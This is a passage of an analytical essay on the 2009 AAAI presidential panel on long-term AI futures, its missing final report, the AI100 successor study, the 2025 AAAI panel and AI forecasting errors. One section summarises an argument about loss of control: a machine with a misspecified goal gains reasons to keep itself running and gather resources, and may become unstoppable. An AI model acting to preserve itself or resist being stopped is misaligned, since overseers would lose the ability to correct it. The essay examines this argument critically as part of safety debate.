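The same group discussed machines that express emotions they don't have, for example by appearing "to care and nurture". Horvitz had recently built a system that asked patients about their symptoms and responded with empathy. In a demonstration described by The New York Times, a mother mentioned her child's diarrhea and an animated face answered, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." One doctor who learned of this praised the system's empathy and told Horvitz, "I have no time for that."

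The doctor's remark shows why such systems are both appealing and worrying. A few kind words from a machine may comfort a patient who would otherwise get none, but they may also make it easier for a clinic to accept that its doctors have no time to be kind.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup couldn't determine whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained the link. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI has not replaced human friends for most of them. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI friend rated the relationship as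 high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social ties to AI companions. The panel deserves credit for raising the subject so early, but its question of what happens to people when a machine shows them feelings it doesn't have is still open. Surveys taken at a single moment can't answer it. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, preferably with a comparison group.

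### Nothing about jobs

The interim report does not discuss employment, although the panelists had. According to The New York Times, they saw "legitimate concern" that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs, and they discussed self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots as possible threats. AAAI had also asked the panel to consider "socioeconomic, legal, and ethical issues". One focus group covered the legal and ethical issues, but no group had economics in its title. The interim report mentions automation only as one of the new things computing has brought and as something people increasingly rely on.

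The chairs were summarizing "several findings" in a few pages, so they may have left jobs for later. The omission still weakens the outreach proposal, because unemployment is the kind of practical, nearer problem to which the panel wanted to redirect the public's attention. Horvitz and Selman listed transportation among the fields that AI would improve, and a truck driver who read that might well have wanted to know how it would affect their job.

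## What happened to the final report?

AAAI appears never to have published the panel's final report, and no copy has been found. Neither AAAI nor the chairs seem to have publicly explained why.

In the summer of 2009, a final report was expected. The New York Times reported in July that a report on the Asilomar meeting would come out later that year. In August, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued".

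Springer reprinted the interim report in 2012 as a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, the book in which Arel and Vinge commented on it. In the chapter's abstract, Horvitz and Selman described the final report as not yet issued. On its own, this is weak evidence that the final report was still unissued in 2012, since authors often don't update the wording of a reprint.

A later article, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), is stronger evidence. It describes the panel's work and refers readers to AAAI's web page for the findings. Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone had both been members of the panel, and they would have had good reason to cite a fuller report if they had known of one.

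As of June 2026, AAAI's page offered the chairs' report, the slides from the IJCAI briefing and a link to the newspaper article. It still referred to what the panel "will address in their report". The link to the chairs' document was labeled "Report from the Panel Chairs", without the word "interim", so a visitor could easily mistake it for the final report before opening it.

Microsoft Research's *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features* (2009) is a set of highlights from the study by Horvitz and Selman ("Features" is presumably a slip for "Futures"). Microsoft dates it to July 2009, a month before the interim report, so it can't be the final report. It may be the slides from the briefing.

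The panel may have written a draft that it never released. No public evidence shows that anything went wrong, or supports any particular explanation if something did.

### A study meant to last a century

In 2014 Horvitz started a much larger project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. In the founding memo, he wrote that many of the subjects the AAAI panel had discussed "would not be easy to address in a single setting". He gave this as a reason for starting a long-term program, not as an explanation for the missing final report, which he didn't mention. Grosz and Stone gave a different but compatible reason, that many people had responded well to the panel.

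Horvitz approached Stanford early in 2014, the university accepted the proposal in June, and AI100 began in December. A standing committee with rotating members runs it. About every five years, the committee recruits a panel to spend a year assessing AI and its effects on society. Under Horvitz's plan, each panel had to produce a final report and a public presentation, and the standing committee had to get the findings to people who could use them. The plan also included a public archive of reports and deliberations. The AAAI panel was a one-year study under one president, with no standing committee to continue its work, and its deliberations still aren't public.

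The memo's list of possible topics is also broader than the interim report's. It includes the economy, which Horvitz and Selman had left out in 2009, as well as warfare and the use of AI to sway voters. On loss of control, Horvitz asked whether "such dystopic outcomes" were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand them. But he expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI into practice, for example in hospitals, to keep outweighing the concerns that some people had raised.

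AAAI panel members led the new project from the start. Grosz was the first chair of the standing committee, and Stone chaired the first study panel. Five of the study panel's 17 members, including Stone and Milind Tambe, had served on the AAAI panel. Unlike the AAAI panel, the study panel also included scholars of law and economics.

The committee had expected several years to prepare. But within months, according to Grosz and Stone, AI was entering daily life so quickly and attracting so much attention that the committee shortened the schedule. The study panel drafted sections of its report in one day in February 2016, revised them over the following months and published the report that September.

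The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, examined eight areas of life in North American cities, including transportation, healthcare, education and employment. It left out military uses. The study panel concentrated on systems built for particular tasks because it thought general intelligence was much further off. It gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

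Two years later, Grosz and Stone wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They noted that driving a car and folding laundry require very different reasoning, so a system's success at one is little evidence that it could do the other. This was a fair description of AI in 2018, but it is no longer accurate. By 2026 Anthropic's Claude was writing most of the company's code, proving properties of other people's software and running alignment experiments, and nobody had to build a separate system for each job.

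AI100 is therefore a successor to the AAAI panel, not a late version of its report. Its first study panel had different members and a different task. That panel also focused on specialized systems, so AI100 doesn't explain why most of the 25 researchers on the 2009 panel doubted an intelligence explosion, which is the view the 2009 panel most needed to give reasons for.

The project has at least kept its schedule. Its second report came out in 2021 and its third in November 2026, when Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel, chaired AI100's standing committee. Stanford HAI, the university institute that administers AI100, summarized the third report as finding that AI "has outrun both expectations and governance". According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the third report also found that scaling, or improving AI by making models and their training larger, is hitting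 limits. Both findings could be true, though limits are hard to predict in a field that has just exceeded expectations.

Although the panel never finished its report, it also influenced researchers outside AI100. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) called the research agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* a natural continuation of efforts such as the AAAI panel. That agenda became the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed.

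### From reassurance to precaution

Three members of the 2009 panel, Horvitz, McIlraith and Stone, have since published advice that differs strikingly from the panel's outreach proposal. They wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) with Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, from their perspective as a founder and leaders of AI100. The paper lists ten priorities, the last of which is to scrutinize potential catastrophes, such as engineered pathogens and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems".

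They wanted researchers to simulate such threats, design systems that fail safely and watch continually for trouble. They also wanted laws to keep powerful systems off the market if developers had not met standards of due diligence. The interim report had proposed nothing so strong. Another of the ten priorities was to study why AI abilities sometimes advance suddenly, which matters for judging how much warning people would get.

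Horvitz and colleagues no longer proposed to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. They proposed to find out how such outcomes could happen and to prevent them, which is a better response to uncertainty. This is not a retraction, since they gave no probability of losing control, didn't discuss an intelligence explosion, and were only three of the 25 panelists.

### The report AAAI did finish

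AAAI's next broad study of the field's future, also by a presidential panel, did produce a full report. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, worked with 24 other researchers from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. Seven of them, including Horvitz and Selman, had been on the earlier panel. Like the 2009 panel, they worked mostly remotely and met once in person. AAAI (2025) published the report in March 2025, with a chapter on each of 17 topics. The organization then held public video discussions of selected chapters. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the first was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in every area.

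Conitzer and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. It contains something the interim report lacked, an argument about loss of control that readers can examine:

- People find it very hard to state exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and got it.
- A capable machine is therefore likely to pursue a goal that differs from what its makers intended.
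- Almost any goal gives the machine a reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources.
- If the machine is more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it.

This argument is open to dispute, but its steps are clear enough that a critic can identify which one they disagree with. The second step, for instance, assumes that a machine pursues a fixed goal single-mindedly, and a system that asked for help when it was unsure might behave quite differently.

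The chapter also describes how the field came to dislike speculation. AI had gone through several "winters", when researchers promised too much and lost the trust of other computer scientists. AI researchers learned to avoid talking about the distant future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom discussed it instead. This history makes the 2009 panel's impatience with futurists easier to understand, though it doesn't show whether the futurists were wrong. By 2025, the chapter says, recent advances had made at least some of their thinking no longer futuristic.

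### What the survey can tell us

The interim report did not state how many of the panelists shared its skepticism. In 2025 AAAI also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from people who worked mainly in academia. The result that attracted the most attention was that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) treated this as support for the claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence.

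It is unclear how many people answered the question behind this percentage. Live Science, in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, and Gizmodo both presented it as 76% of all 475 respondents. But AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If a similar share chose the AGI questions, the figure would be 76% of roughly 150 to 260 people, who had picked the subject because it interested them.

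The survey's question also differs from the one the panel faced in 2009. Someone can doubt that scaling will be enough and still expect a new idea to produce AGI soon. Arel had expected such a breakthrough in 2012. Researchers who doubt scaling therefore don't necessarily doubt an intelligence explosion, and the survey is best read as a record of what many AI researchers thought about one route to AGI in early 2025.

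Forecasts from that period were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, although they had the most obvious motive to exaggerate.

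The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had been more optimistic than most people, but even he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem that hard by the end of 2027.

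He also found one general reason for the errors, at least in his own forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast progress about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Horvitz and Selman had faced a similar difficulty in 2009, when they described disappointing research progress alongside applications that were arriving faster.

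Todd's review doesn't show that the 76% were wrong. He credits recent progress to larger initial training, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model's successful attempts), more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Respondents who took "current approaches" to mean only larger initial training can argue that the other three were the new ideas the field needed. Those who meant all four have more reason to doubt their prediction.

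Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. His clearest examples of underestimation are the revenue of AI companies and scores on tests of mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Still, when experts were wrong about AI's abilities, they mostly underestimated how fast those abilities would improve. That is a good reason to be skeptical when a majority of AI researchers say that something is a long way off, especially when, as in 2009, they don't say why.
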